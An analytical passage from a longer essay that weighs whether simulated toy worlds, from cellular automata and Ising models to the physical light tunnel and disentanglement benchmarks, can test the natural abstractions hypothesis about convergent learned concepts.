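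Meteorologists do divide this range into levels. Isidoro Orlanski's widely used 1975 scheme puts boundaries at 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 kilometres. Because each boundary is ten times the last, they look more like a convention than a discovery about where one kind of motion ends and another begins.

Weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into cells and calculate only average conditions in each. A formula stands in for whatever happens inside a cell, much as x/2 stood in for y. In 1974, Akio Arakawa and Wayne Schubert based an influential formula for storm clouds on the explicit assumption that some area is large enough to contain many clouds but small enough to cover only part of a weather system. Suppose every 100 square kilometres contains four independent clouds on average. A cell 100 kilometres wide then contains about 400 clouds, and their number varies by about 5 percent from cell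 to cell. A cell 10 kilometres wide contains about four, and the number varies by about 50 percent. At that width, the average number of clouds is no longer a reliable basis for the formula, but the cells are still too coarse to represent each cloud properly.

Modellers call this range of cell sizes the grey zone. The rising and sinking air that the sun drives on a clear day also has a grey zone, at smaller cell sizes. Honnert, Masson and Couvreux measured it in 2011 by averaging very detailed simulations over larger and larger cells. When the cells were roughly a quarter as wide as the turbulent layer was deep, about half the turbulent energy was inside the cells and half was in motions large enough for the grid to represent. For a layer one kilometre deep, that means cells of about 250 metres. A model doesn't steadily improve as its cells shrink through this range, because a formula designed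 for motions hidden entirely inside the cells may also count some that the grid already represents.

However, turbulence is only partly a counterexample to natural abstractions. In Kolmogorov's theory, the typical strength of eddies at every intermediate size depends on one number, the rate at which energy passes from large eddies to small ones. Someone who measures the eddies at one size can estimate this rate and then predict their typical strength at another. This is close to redundancy, one of the two conditions for a natural latent, and it doesn't require a gap between scales. The other condition, mediation, is more doubtful. The rate summarises the statistics of the flow but doesn't specify where individual gusts will occur. Neighbouring sizes also exchange energy directly, so an observer who knows the overall rate can still learn something from a strong eddy about the slightly smaller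 ones nearby.

### The patchwork argument

Margot Stakenborg (2026), in *An Ontology of Representations*, uses the dependence on scale to argue against convergence. Physicists use different theories at different scales, and she argues that one theory often doesn't turn smoothly into the next. For example, wave optics approaches ray optics as the wavelength of light shrinks, except at a caustic, a bright curve where rays bunch together. Ray optics predicts infinite brightness there, whereas real light forms a pattern of fringes. Physicists need special approximations to derive the fringes from wave optics.

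If physics is a patchwork of this kind, training a network on data from more scales may not give it a single set of concepts. Stakenborg thinks current networks agree largely because people collected their training data at the human scale, with instruments designed around human senses and theories. A network trained only on quantum simulations might form concepts that don't translate into ours. She accepts that networks may still converge across many scales that matter to people.

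She also challenges the gas example. To calculate the entropy of a gas, a physicist divides its possible states into cells and counts them, but nothing in the physics fixes the size of the cells. Temperature corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the particles in an ideal gas, but not in a box of radiation.

The size of the cells matters less than this suggests. Halving the volume of every cell doubles every count, which adds the same constant to every entropy, so differences in entropy don't change. The energy doesn't depend on the cells. The choice of large-scale variables matters more than the size of the cells.

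A realist can reply that some choices of variables work and others don't, whatever the observer prefers. *Understanding probability and irreversibility in the Mori-Zwanzig projection operator formalism* (2021) discusses Robertson's proposal that a way of discarding detail is justified if it reveals large-scale behaviour that follows its own laws. The paper adds an argument from mode-coupling theory, which physicists use for dense liquids. In a simple version of this theory, the same methods of discarding detail that lead to equilibrium in other systems can give a system that never reaches it. So the methods can't be what produces the approach to equilibrium, which depends instead on whether the memory decays quickly. In the two-variable system, an observer can ignore y at any value of ε, but can't choose whether the resulting prediction is accurate.

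This reply is convincing for the gas. It also shows that depending on scale is different from depending on the observer, since two observers who study the same gas at the same scale will find the same variables work. But the reply relies on a short memory, so it gives no reason to prefer one dividing line in turbulence over another. Turbulence doesn't fit neatly into the patchwork picture either, because a theory can have a scale to itself only if it can ignore most of what happens at neighbouring scales.

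One reader of Stakenborg's essay objected that shared training data can't fully explain what networks learn. In this reader's experiments, shuffling the time order of the data removed 95 percent of the signal. That suggests the network used the order of events, but part of the data came from novels, where the writer decides what happens next. The result therefore doesn't show whether the network learned structure in the world or structure that people put into their descriptions of it.

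Toy worlds have so far contributed little to this dispute. To test whether concepts from different scales fit together, a world needs at least two scales with different useful descriptions, and a scene built from a list of colours and shapes has only one scale.

### Is the problem simulation, or the choice of toy?

Defenders of toy worlds can point out that a simulation doesn't need a gap between scales. Programmers routinely simulate turbulence from the equations of fluid flow. They can also simulate matter at a critical point, such as the temperature and pressure at which a liquid and its vapour become indistinguishable and patches of higher and lower density appear at every size. Honnert and colleagues' measurements of the grey zone also came from simulations. Defenders can therefore argue that if a gas is too easy a test, the experimenter should simulate a harder system.

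The defence is right that simulation doesn't inherently create a gap. In the two-variable system, the builder removes the gap by changing ε. But a simulation may still cover much less of the range of scales than the real system does. A grid with 1,024 points along each side has over a billion points, but its longest wave is only 512 times as long as its shortest, because a wave needs at least two points. In the lowest kilometre of the atmosphere, the largest eddies are about a million times the size of the smallest. A simulation on such a grid can reproduce the lack of a gap between neighbouring scales, but it can't show what happens to a summary across the whole range.

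A more serious difficulty is that builders have a reason to prefer toy worlds with a gap between scales. In a gas, conservation laws supply the correct summary, so the builder can score a learner against it. Nobody has a comparable summary for a turbulent flow. The worlds with known answers therefore tend to be the ones where learners would most easily agree, so success in them is weak evidence about other worlds. But the critics have not shown that human concepts usually refer to systems without such gaps. "Gust" and "cloud" probably do, while "gear" and "chair" probably don't, and nobody has counted how many concepts fall into each group.

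A builder can remove the gap and still know the right answer by making a family of worlds that differ only in ε. Suppose random kicks to x keep the two-variable system moving, and a learner observes only x. Once the effect of the starting state has faded, y is exactly the weighted average of past values of x in the memory term, so the builder knows at every ε what the learner needs to remember. With ε = 0.01, this average is nearly the same as x/2, so a probe can hardly show whether the network has stored it separately. With ε = 1, the two are easy to distinguish, which makes the world without a gap a better test of what the network has learned. If networks of different designs agreed at ε = 0.01 but disagreed more as ε approached 1, the critics would have good reason not to extend the result for a gas to the weather.

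## Low noise and independent factors against measured data

Toy worlds are tidier than measured data in other ways besides the gap between scales. Most have little or no noise, and their builders usually draw the factors independently. Critics say this makes recovery too easy. A noiseless world may also leave out the mechanism under test, because Wentworth's theory relies on noise to explain why the world has short summaries at all.

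### How noise produces a summary

*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the idea with a mouse running from a cat. The mouse needs to track the cat's position and direction, which have lasting effects, but not each of its hairs, because noise soon swamps any effect a hair might have. On Wentworth's account, influences in the physical world pass through many intermediate steps, and noise and chaos destroy information along the way. Only information that each step transmits almost perfectly gets far, and it is a small part of the original information, so a short summary can hold it.

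The Telephone Theorem, which covers only the limit of an infinite chain, makes part of this precise. It takes its name from the party game in which players whisper a message along a line. For a chain of states

M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …

each depending only on the one before, Lang, Chan and Jenner proved that there are functions fₙ such that

P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | fₙ(Mₙ)),

and fₙ(Mₙ) converges to a limit as n grows. The equation means that fₙ keeps everything Mₙ reveals about the start. One can take fₙ(Mₙ) to be the probabilities that an observer of Mₙ would give to each possible starting state. The proof relies on the fact that information about M₀ can't increase along the chain and can't fall below zero. The losses must therefore shrink towards nothing, so observers far along the chain give almost the same probabilities as their neighbours.

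*Uncharitable Summary*, a reader's comment on the theorem, calls the mathematics "pretty tautological", since the second part amounts to saying that one can't keep losing information forever. The summary still depends on how someone has divided the world into M₀, M₁ and so on, and the theorem doesn't limit how large the summary can be. Wentworth had called it "basically proven" that the information relevant far away is low-dimensional, but Lang, Chan and Jenner objected that the theorems don't address the dimension.

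This last limit matters most for toy worlds. If every step copies the state perfectly, the theorem still holds, but fₙ has to keep the whole state. For fₙ to keep less, something in the world, such as noise or chaos, has to destroy the detail.

### One bit, copied a hundred times

Suppose a world stores one bit, and each step copies it with a probability p of flipping it. After n steps, the correlation between the copy and the original is

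(1 − 2p)ⁿ.

With no noise, the correlation between the original and the last copy after 100 steps is 1. With a flip chance of 1 percent per step, it is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 0.13, and someone who guesses the original from the last copy is right only 57 percent of the time. With a flip chance of 10 percent, the correlation is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰.

A quantity can survive much more noise if the world stores it in many copies and keeps repairing them. Suppose there are 11 copies. At each step, every copy has a 10 percent chance of flipping, and then all 11 take the majority value. The majority value changes only if at least six copies flip in the same step, which happens about once in 3,400 steps.

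| How the world stores the bit | Flip chance | Correlation after 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One copy | 1% | 0.82 | 0.13 | 2 in a billion |
| One copy | 10% | 0.11 | 2 in 10 billion | effectively 0 |
| 11 copies with a vote at each step | 10% | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.55 |
| 21 copies with a vote at each step | 10% | 0.99997 | 0.9997 | 0.997 |

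Extra copies help little without the repairs. If the 11 copies evolved independently for 100 steps and voted only at the end, the correlation would still be less than 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Solid objects have a similar repair mechanism. When heat knocks an atom in a gear slightly out of place, its neighbours pull it back, so the gear keeps its shape and its parts keep turning together.

A toy world might have 1,000 unprotected bits and one bit protected by 21 copies and a majority vote. With a 10 percent chance of flipping at each step, the state after 100 steps reveals practically nothing about the original values of the 1,000 bits but leaves only about 0.002 bits of uncertainty about the protected one. The protected bit is therefore the natural latent between the first state and the last. Without noise, the last state reveals all 1,001 bits, and the natural latent is all of them together. Training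 on the noiseless world does little to favor the protected bit, so a learner's failure to single it out isn't evidence against the hypothesis.

Noise can also reveal planted factors that aren't natural. Suppose an object's colour appears in 400 pixels and a lamp's brightness in only one. In a clean image, a network can read both perfectly. If the builder adds independent noise to every pixel, averaging over the object reduces the noise in its colour by a factor of 20, but the noise in the lamp's brightness stays the same. With enough noise, the lamp's brightness becomes hard to read while the colour, which many pixels share, remains readable.

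A chaotic program can have much the same effect without random numbers. For example, one rule doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4 and then 0.8. Each step doubles any error, so an observer who measures the starting number to one part in a million can predict almost nothing after 20 steps. An observer loses detail about the balls bouncing in a box in the same way. This doesn't happen in a benchmark like dSprites, because each picture is an exact function of its factors and nothing changes over time.

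### When the factors go together

In real data, factors often vary together. Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2020), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, give the example of foot length and height. To test how such correlations affect what a model learns, they chose pairs of factors in existing image datasets and sampled the images so that the two factors tended to rise together. In one version of Shapes3D, for example, larger objects tended to have larger viewing angles. They trained 2,880 models without labels, using the same six VAE methods as Locatello and colleagues, and another 1,380 with partial supervision.

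They measured how hard it was to separate two factors in a network's internal variables, with higher scores meaning more mixing. For size and viewing angle, the average score was 0.08 with no correlation and rose to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as they made the correlation stronger. The typical score for other pairs stayed at 0.08 or 0.09. The effect was smaller in other datasets, where the strongest correlation raised the score from 0.11 to 0.17 for a pair of factors in dSprites and from 0.16 to 0.20 for a pair in MPI3D, a dataset of photographs.

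Träuble and colleagues also proved a result that explains the mixing. These methods assume that their internal variables are independent, so if the true factors are correlated, then under some smoothness conditions a model can match the data perfectly only by mixing them. The mixed code therefore fits better than the separated one, whereas Locatello and colleagues had shown that the two can fit equally well when the factors are independent.

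Suppose height and foot length, each measured in standard deviations from the average, follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum divided by √2 has a variance of 1.8, their difference divided by √2 has a variance of 0.2, and the two are independent. A learner trained to find independent variables will therefore store overall size, which accounts for 90 percent of the variance, and foot length relative to height. In the network with the best disentanglement score on strongly correlated Shapes3D data, one variable similarly followed the main line of the correlation and another ran at right angles to it.

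This is a failure by a disentanglement score, but not necessarily under the theory of natural latents. If a common cause such as overall growth produces the correlation, height and foot length are independent given that cause, and either measurement alone leaves only 20 percent of the cause's variance unexplained. That makes the cause a rough natural latent, which people describe when they call someone "big". In the Shapes3D experiment, however, size and viewing angle were correlated only because the experimenters sampled them that way. The networks learned this artificial regularity just as they might have learned a natural one.

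The networks also retained more information about the separate factors than the mixing suggests. A network trained on strongly correlated data could rebuild images with combinations of size and angle that were absent from its training data. A simple correction using only 100 labelled images reduced the score of 0.38 to 0.17 and the score of 0.26 to 0.10. Training on pairs of images that differed in just one factor often separated the factors perfectly, however strong the correlation. Nearby video frames can supply similar pairs, because most of a scene stays the same from one moment to the next. In these experiments, though, the one factor that differed in each pair came from the builders' list, so the list still guided the learning.

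### One scene, rendered and photographed

Träuble and colleagues changed how the factors varied but kept the images from existing datasets. In *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World*, Gondal and colleagues (2019) photographed real objects but kept the factors independent by recording every combination of them. They built a closed stage in which a robot arm held up 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. Seven factors varied: the object's colour, shape and size, the background colour, the camera height, and the angles of the arm's two joints. The resulting dataset, MPI3D, has over a million photographs. The team also rendered the same scenes in two styles, one simplified and one so realistic that the images looked almost the same as the photographs.

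They trained 270 models, again with the six VAE methods. Networks trained on the simple renderings failed completely to reconstruct photographs. Those trained on the realistic renderings usually got the background, camera height and arm position right, but often got the object wrong.

*Weakly Supervised Disentangled Generative Causal Representation Learning* (2020) reports a similar test, in which TCVAE, a common method, scored 0.58 for disentanglement both when it trained and tested on realistic renderings and when it trained and tested on photographs. The score fell to 0.36 when a network trained on renderings was tested on photographs, and to 0.34 in the other direction. So on this measure photographs were no harder to learn from than renderings, and the difficulty was in moving a trained network from one to the other. That difficulty is weak evidence about convergence, because two networks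 can form the same summary of a scene even if neither works on the other's images. *Closed-Loop Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement with β-VAE Distillation and Diffusion Probabilistic Feedback* (2024) reports a disappointing result on MPI3D for a newer method and suggests camera distortions and reflections as possible causes. The TCVAE scores make these less likely as a general explanation, though a particular method may still be sensitive to them.

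Results on renderings did help in choosing a method and settings for photographs. Gondal and colleagues took the method and settings that had done best on renderings and compared them with a random choice on photographs. Those chosen using realistic renderings beat the random choice 72 percent of the time, and those chosen using simple renderings beat it 78 percent of the time, against 50 percent for chance. They were surprised that the simple renderings did better. With only three random seeds per setting, the six-point difference may not mean much, but the result doesn't support the idea that a more realistic simulation is always a better guide.

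The best networks separated background colour and camera height fairly well but had trouble telling a cone from a pyramid or olive from brown. Gondal and colleagues suggest that this is because the first two factors change many more pixels. The theory of natural latents also predicts that background colour will be easier to learn, because many patches of the image reveal it. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the simpler one that training rewards networks for getting large areas right.

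### Physical devices with a known answer

In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices that produce real measurements with a known causal structure. One is a wind tunnel with two fans, a hatch and several barometers. The other is a light tunnel with a coloured light source at one end, a camera at the other, and two rotating polarisers between them. A computer sets the controls and records the sensor readings, and can collect millions of observations a day.

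The builders know which variables affect which because well-understood physics links most of them, and they checked the links with randomised experiments. Their list of causes isn't quite complete. Some effects may be too weak for those experiments to detect, and the air pressure outside the wind tunnel affects all its barometers at once.

One of their tests shows that a method can look reliable on noisy simulated data but be unreliable on real measurements. Under Malus's law, the share of light that passes through polarisers at angles θ₁ and θ₂ is proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). The team ran a program that searches for formulas five times on measurements from the tunnel. The formulas fitted the data about equally well but depended heavily on the random starting point. When the team instead generated data from Malus's law and added bell-curve noise, the program found the correct formula every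 time.

In a 2025 study, Gamella and colleagues used the light tunnel to test three methods of causal representation learning. The hidden causes were the five inputs: the brightness of the red, green and blue lights and the angles of the two polarisers. The team also built a noiseless simulator of the tunnel so they could run each method on real and simulated data from the same inputs.

The first method, contrastive learning, compared images from the normal setup with images from five others, where the experimenters had shifted the average of one input in each. Its mean correlation coefficient with the true inputs was 0.891 on the simulator but 0.285 on the real tunnel, where repeated runs also produced very different causal diagrams. The method assumes that the same inputs always give the same image, but in the tunnel they don't, because the light source flickers 2,000 times a second and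 the sensors add noise. The polarisers also change the relative strength of these two disturbances, so the noise isn't a fixed amount added to each measurement.

The second, CITRIS, learns from sequences in which the experimenters intervene on the inputs and record which one they changed. It failed in both settings, with an average R² between each input and the internal variable meant to represent it of 0.12 on the simulator and 0.09 on the tunnel.

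The third compares different measurements of the same moment and is meant to keep what they have in common. It recovered the three colours from images and light-sensor readings. When the inputs were images and a sensor that measured a polariser's angle almost exactly, it failed to recover the angle because the network that processed the images did not detect it. The results were about as good on the simulator as on the tunnel.

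### What the failures count against

Gamella and colleagues note that such a method can fail either because the data break an assumption it relies on or because training doesn't find the solution that exists in theory. They attribute the contrastive method's failure to a broken assumption, since it did well on the simulator and noise was the main difference between the two settings. This is good evidence for the critics. The method relies on images having no noise, and the simulator's images had none, so success on the simulator didn't show how the method would do on noisy images.

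Noise doesn't explain the other two failures, because both methods also did badly without it. The team searched widely for good settings and checked their code on the methods' original synthetic tasks, but they couldn't rule out the networks' design or a shortage of data as the cause. These failures are therefore mainly evidence against the learners or their training.

They are weak evidence against natural abstractions, because the five inputs may not be the natural latents of the images. A patch near the centre of an image shows the light that passed through both polarisers. Apart from a small leak and some colour distortion, a source at full brightness with the polarisers 30 degrees apart looks the same there as a source at 75 percent brightness with the polarisers aligned, since cos²(30°) = 0.75. Many central patches show the colour and brightness of the transmitted light, but none shows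 the source's setting or either polariser's angle on its own. The polarisers' separate positions are visible only in a halo of reflections around the edge of the image.

So the theory would have us expect a variable for the transmitted light, which isn't on the builders' list. A network that found it could still get a poor score for the angles. The study scored only the five inputs, so we can't tell from it whether any network found that variable.

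In an apparently contrary result, *CDFM* (2026) reports that a model trained entirely on synthetic data did well at working out causal relationships in the light tunnel. But the model was given the measured variables and only had to infer which affected which. Natural abstractions concern the earlier step of finding the variables.

### Real devices still have builders

Even in the light tunnel, people made many of the choices at issue in the circularity argument. A program drew the five inputs from a causal model that the researchers had written. *CIDER-FM* (2026), which uses the same data, describes the commands to the lights and polarisers as the output of "a software SCM", a structural causal model that sets some values according to others. Gamella and colleagues acknowledge that the causal structure of the inputs is therefore synthetic. Their benchmark can test assumptions about how inputs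 turn into images, but not about how real-world causes depend on one another.

In a physical device, light and sensors replace the drawing program, so the builder no longer controls the whole observation channel. The builder still chooses the camera and where to put it. Engineers also decided to give the tunnel two polarisers and MPI3D's arm two joints.

It is hard to give up this control and still know the correct answers. *The Causal Chambers* concedes that the need for a reliable answer limits how large and complex the devices can be. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) notes that real datasets seldom come with labels for the true causes. Its experiments use *CausalVerse* (2025), a collection of detailed simulations with 200,000 images and 3 million video frames. Simulations have become much richer since dSprites, but researchers still use them because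 the true causes are known.

### Adding realism in stages

Defenders of toy worlds can accept all this and conclude that researchers should work in stages, starting with a simple environment whose answer they know, then adding noise, correlated factors and real sensors until it resembles the world they care about. If a result disappears at some stage, the researchers learn which simplification it depended on. Gamella and colleagues describe the light tunnel as a "stepping stone" in this sense, and still consider synthetic data crucial for developing new methods.

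For example, testing the contrastive method only on the tunnel would have given a score of 0.285 without showing whether the method, the code or the noise was to blame. The comparison with the simulator suggested that it was the noise. But the move from simulator to tunnel simultaneously added flicker, sensor noise and the polarisers' effect on both. Adding these to the simulator one by one would show which of them lowered the score, or whether some other difference between the simulator and the tunnel did.

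Critics reply that added noise is itself a design choice and can determine which summaries survive. Suppose an object covers 400 pixels and the builder adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the brightness of each. The average brightness then has noise of only 0.005, while the difference between two neighbouring pixels has noise of about 0.14. If the builder instead adds a single random value, with the same standard deviation, to all 400 pixels, the average has noise of 0.1 and the differences have none. The builder will therefore find that overall brightness is the robust summary under independent noise, but that contrast is under shared noise.

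The 1,001-bit world has the same problem. One bit became the natural latent because the builder gave it 21 copies and a vote. A learner that recovered it would only have recovered the bit the builder had chosen to protect.

This reply is right about any single choice of noise, but a builder can try several. If a summary survives independent noise, flicker and missing pixels, no one of these choices explains its survival. Recordings from real instruments would help too, since the program that found Malus's law under bell-curve noise could not find it reliably in data from a real sensor. The builder can also leave out noise and use chaotic rules, so that the dynamics determine which quantities last.

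## Simulated worlds with rules but no designated factors

The builder who gave one bit 21 copies and a vote decided which summary would survive. In a world with only rules, the rules should determine which summary survives, but a builder can still search for a concept that people chose in advance. The bouncing balls are an example. Any physicist could name energy as a summary before running the program, so a builder who looks for energy inside a network is looking for such a concept.

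To answer the circularity argument, a rule-only world has to meet three conditions:

1. No high-level variable appears in the code. This applies to the observation channel and the training labels as well as the update rule.
2. The builder fixes the criterion for an abstraction before seeing any results, and the criterion rejects empty summaries.
3. The builder could not simply have written the target down. The rules determine it, but finding it takes a search, a calculation or a trained learner.

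Cellular automata and spin systems come closest to meeting these conditions. Physicists have searched both for good summaries, mostly without natural abstractions in mind.

### A search through 256 automata

An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each black or white. All the cells update at the same time, and a cell's next colour depends only on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. There are eight ways to colour three cells, so a rule is a list of eight next colours, one for each way, and there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Stephen Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255 by reading each list as a binary number.

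Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), and, at greater length, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), asked which of these rules have a simpler large-scale description. They divided the row into blocks of N cells and used a map P to give each block pattern a coarse colour. They then looked for a coarse rule B that satisfies

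P(Aᴺ(x₁, x₂, x₃)) = B(P(x₁), P(x₂), P(x₃))

for every possible pattern of three neighbouring blocks x₁, x₂ and x₃. On the left, one runs the fine rule A for N steps and then finds the coarse colour of the middle block. On the right, one finds the coarse colours first and then runs the coarse rule for one step. If the two sides always agree, the operations commute, and one can predict the coarse picture indefinitely without knowing the details. The condition fails if two sets of blocks have the same coarse colours but lead to different ones.

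With two coarse colours, there are 2^(2ᴺ) − 2 possible maps for blocks of N cells, leaving out the two that give every block the same colour. There are 14 maps for blocks of two cells and 65,534 for blocks of four. Israeli and Goldenfeld tried every map for blocks of up to four cells. In a second search, which allowed more coarse colours, they merged two block patterns, then merged any others that the condition forced together. This search failed if all the patterns merged into a single state.

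Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random, is one of their successes. Under this rule, a cell becomes black when it and both its neighbours are black, or when it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Israeli and Goldenfeld used blocks of three cells and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black.

Three black cells in a row can only come from five in a row one step earlier, those five only from seven, and those seven only from nine. So the middle block is all black after three steps only if all nine cells were black at the start. The coarse rule is therefore rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Under this rule, black regions shrink from both ends.

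This coarse rule is always accurate, but it soon has almost nothing to predict, because the coarse picture turns almost entirely white while the detailed one stays busy. If each cell starts black or white with equal probability, one block in 8 is all black at the start, one in 512 after one coarse step, and one in 32,768 after two.

### What the count of 240 includes

Israeli and Goldenfeld report that they coarse-grained 240 of the 256 rules. Because some of these successes are very weak, the total is weaker evidence that simple worlds have summaries than it sounds.

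Israeli and Goldenfeld give an example with rule 110, which can carry out any computation and therefore has no general shortcut for predicting everything it will do. Rule 110 never produces the pattern white-black-white-black-white. If P maps this five-cell pattern to black and all others to white, every coarse cell is white after one coarse step and stays white. The coarse rule is rule 0, which turns every cell white. This meets the commuting condition, and P isn't constant, but the summary contains no information about what happens after the start. They acknowledge that this result is trivial.

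The same trick works for most of the other rules. Wolfram Science's *Surjectivity and injectivity [of cellular automaton maps]* reports that exactly 30 elementary rules are onto, meaning that every pattern has a predecessor. Under each of the other 226, some finite pattern can never appear after the start, so a large enough block gives a reduction to rule 0.

The sixteen rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain are all onto. They are rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, and the versions obtained by swapping left and right or black and white. The other 14 onto rules are parity rules, in which a cell's next colour depends on whether a certain set of cells in its neighbourhood contains an odd or even number of black ones. For these, recording whether each pair of cells contains an odd number of black ones is always a valid coarse-graining. The 226 trivial reductions and 14 parity rules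 add up to exactly 240, so one could reach that total without finding a useful summary.

In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) extended the search for two-colour coarse rules to blocks of seven cells. They found 56 new coarse-grainings, but 32 of them were reductions to rule 0 or its all-black counterpart, rule 255. They still found no coarse-graining for twenty rules, the original sixteen and four others. Those four are not onto, so they must reduce to rule 0 at some larger block size.

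The figure of 240 is a poor estimate of how many rules have an interesting abstraction. These points don't make it wrong as a count of rules with a closed coarse description, meaning one whose future can be predicted from its present state alone.

### Ruling out empty summaries

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) gives a version of the commuting condition for systems with randomness. Let X be the detailed state and Z the coarse one. Z is an emergent level if the detailed past is no better than the coarse past for predicting the coarse future:

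I(Z future; X past) = I(Z future; Z past),

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. A builder can adopt this criterion before running anything. But a constant Z satisfies it, because both sides are then zero. So does Z = X, which leaves nothing out.

*Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) describes a way to rule out the constant summary. Research on causal emergence compares cause and effect at different levels of description, and later work in this field has required the coarse state to predict the detailed state to a set accuracy. A coarse-graining is then usable only if it can predict the coarse future and recover the details from the coarse state, both with small error.

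The reduction of rule 110 to rule 0 fails the second requirement completely, and the reduction of rule 146 to rule 128 does little better. In the latter, with a random start, the coarse colour carries 0.54 of the 3 bits in a block, but only 0.02 bits after one coarse step.

Rule 146 also has coarse-grainings that lose almost no information. For one of them, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged only block patterns whose differences have no lasting effect. For blocks of eleven cells, this reduced 2,048 patterns to 1,396 coarse states. Describing a block then takes 10.4 bits instead of 11, so the coarse description is barely shorter than the full one. The criterion therefore also needs a limit on size, and the builder has to set all these limits before the search.

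Rule 184, a simple model of traffic on a one-lane road, gives a much better result. A black cell is a car, a white cell is empty road, and a car moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty. The rule contains no term for traffic jams. With blocks of two cells, the number of cars in each block gives three coarse states that meet the commuting condition. They correspond roughly to empty road, flowing traffic and jams. Larger blocks give better compression. A formula that Israeli and Goldenfeld fitted to their results gives 21 coarse states for blocks of ten cells, which have 1,024 possible patterns.

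Cars never appear or vanish, so on a circular road their total number is the same in an early state and a much later one, like the energy of the bouncing balls. But the total is not a complete natural latent between those times. On a road less than half full, the jams eventually clear, and the cars then move together and keep the same gaps forever. Two late states therefore share the whole pattern of gaps as well as the number of cars. A summary can be enough to predict its own future values perfectly and still omit much of what two times have in common, so a builder looking for natural latents has to test for mediation and redundancy separately.

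Israeli and Goldenfeld required exact agreement, partly because automata have no natural small quantity on which to base an approximation. The definition of a natural latent allows small errors, so more summaries qualify, but someone must choose how much error to allow. *Cellular Automata* (2026), a review, describes the search for an approximate coarse rule, possibly with some randomness, and notes that the rule often has to preserve correlations between cells as well as their average values. Jain and Nichele (2025), in *Frequency-Histogram Coarse Graining in Elementary Cellular Automata and 2D CA*, compress automata into smaller blocks and publish the results at different filtering levels. This avoids showing only the most attractive picture, but deciding which level contains an abstraction still requires a criterion.

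### Spins and what they reveal about distant regions

In the Ising model, a simplified magnet, each site on a grid has a spin that points up or down, and neighbouring spins tend to point the same way. A program that simulates the model has variables for the spins, the temperature and the strength of the interaction, but none for the large regions of mostly aligned spins that can form.

*Mutual Information, Neural Networks and the Renormalization Group* (Koch-Janusz and Ringel, 2017) introduced a way to find the important variables of such a system without knowing them in advance. The method takes a small block of spins, ignores a buffer zone around it, and uses a neural network to search for a variable H that depends only on the block and has as much mutual information as possible with the region beyond the buffer. This is close to Wentworth's original idea of an abstraction as the information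 relevant "far away".

An invented example shows what the criterion selects. Suppose a large region has an overall direction, up or down with equal probability. Each block in it has four spins, and each spin independently matches the overall direction with probability 0.8. Each block also has four extra cells in one of two checkerboard patterns, chosen by an independent coin toss for each block.

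A network that can store one bit and has to reproduce the block should store the checkerboard, which lets it get all four extra cells right instead of two. Storing the majority direction of the spins reduces the expected number of errors by only about 1.3. But the checkerboard reveals nothing about other blocks, while the majority direction reveals about 0.52 bits about the region's overall direction. The criterion therefore selects the majority direction and rejects the checkerboard. It would reject the lamp that lights a single pixel for the same reason.

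In the Ising model, the method selects the overall direction of the block, the variable physicists had long used when replacing blocks of spins with single spins. There is also a mathematical reason to expect such a variable to be useful. Suppose the blocks form a chain in which each interacts only with its immediate neighbours, and H keeps everything a block reveals about the rest of the chain. Given the whole block, the left and right sides are independent, and their probabilities depend on the block only through H. They are therefore also independent given H, so H satisfies mediation. *Optimal Renormalization Group Transformation from Information Theory* (Lenggenhager, Gökmen and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result. If the new variables capture all of this information, the range of their interactions is no greater than that of the original interactions.

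*Application of deep neural networks for computing the renormalization group flow* (2025) divides a two-dimensional field into cells and trains a network to convert each cell into one coarse variable and three features to be discarded. The training minimises the mutual information among the discarded features, so that whatever they share ends up in the coarse variable. The paper notes that this is equivalent to maximising the coarse variable's information about its surroundings. These two principles resemble the two conditions for a natural latent, since the first favours discarded features that are independent of each other and the second favours a coarse variable that can also be inferred from distant parts.

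### Why an independent theory is a better standard

Renormalisation theory describes how a system's description changes as one zooms out. A physicist replaces each block of spins with a single new spin, works out how the new spins interact, and repeats the process. A quantity is "relevant" if its effect grows with each repetition. In the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical temperature, doubling the block's width multiplies the effect of a weak magnetic field by about 3.7 and that of a small temperature change by 2. The effects of most other small changes shrink.

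*Relevance in the Renormalization Group and in Information Theory* (Gordon et al., 2020) compares this notion of relevance with one from information theory. It shows that, for systems that a field theory can describe, both notions select the variables whose correlations fall most slowly with distance. In the critical Ising model, when the distance grows sixteenfold, the correlation between two spins halves, while the correlation between the energies of two small patches falls by a factor of 256. A variable based on the spins' direction therefore gives more information about distant regions than one based on their local energy.

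A builder's list of factors can't be wrong in the way a theory can, because a scene contains whatever factors the builder puts in it. Physicists developed renormalisation theory to explain why very different materials behave alike near a critical point, and laboratory measurements could have contradicted it. But fluids and magnets with one preferred axis do follow the same power laws near their critical points, as the theory predicts. So when a network's summary matches one of the theory's relevant variables, it matches something that had already passed tests unrelated to the network.

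However, the information criterion is not completely independent of renormalisation theory, because Koch-Janusz and Ringel designed it to find what renormalisation keeps. The agreement that Gordon and colleagues found is partly a mathematical result about two definitions, and would hold even if no ordinary network ever formed these variables. The research is therefore good evidence for the abstractability claim, that some systems with simple local rules have short summaries at a distance. It is weaker evidence for convergence, because Koch-Janusz and Ringel trained the network to find information about distant regions. A network trained to predict each spin from its neighbours might not represent the direction of the block.

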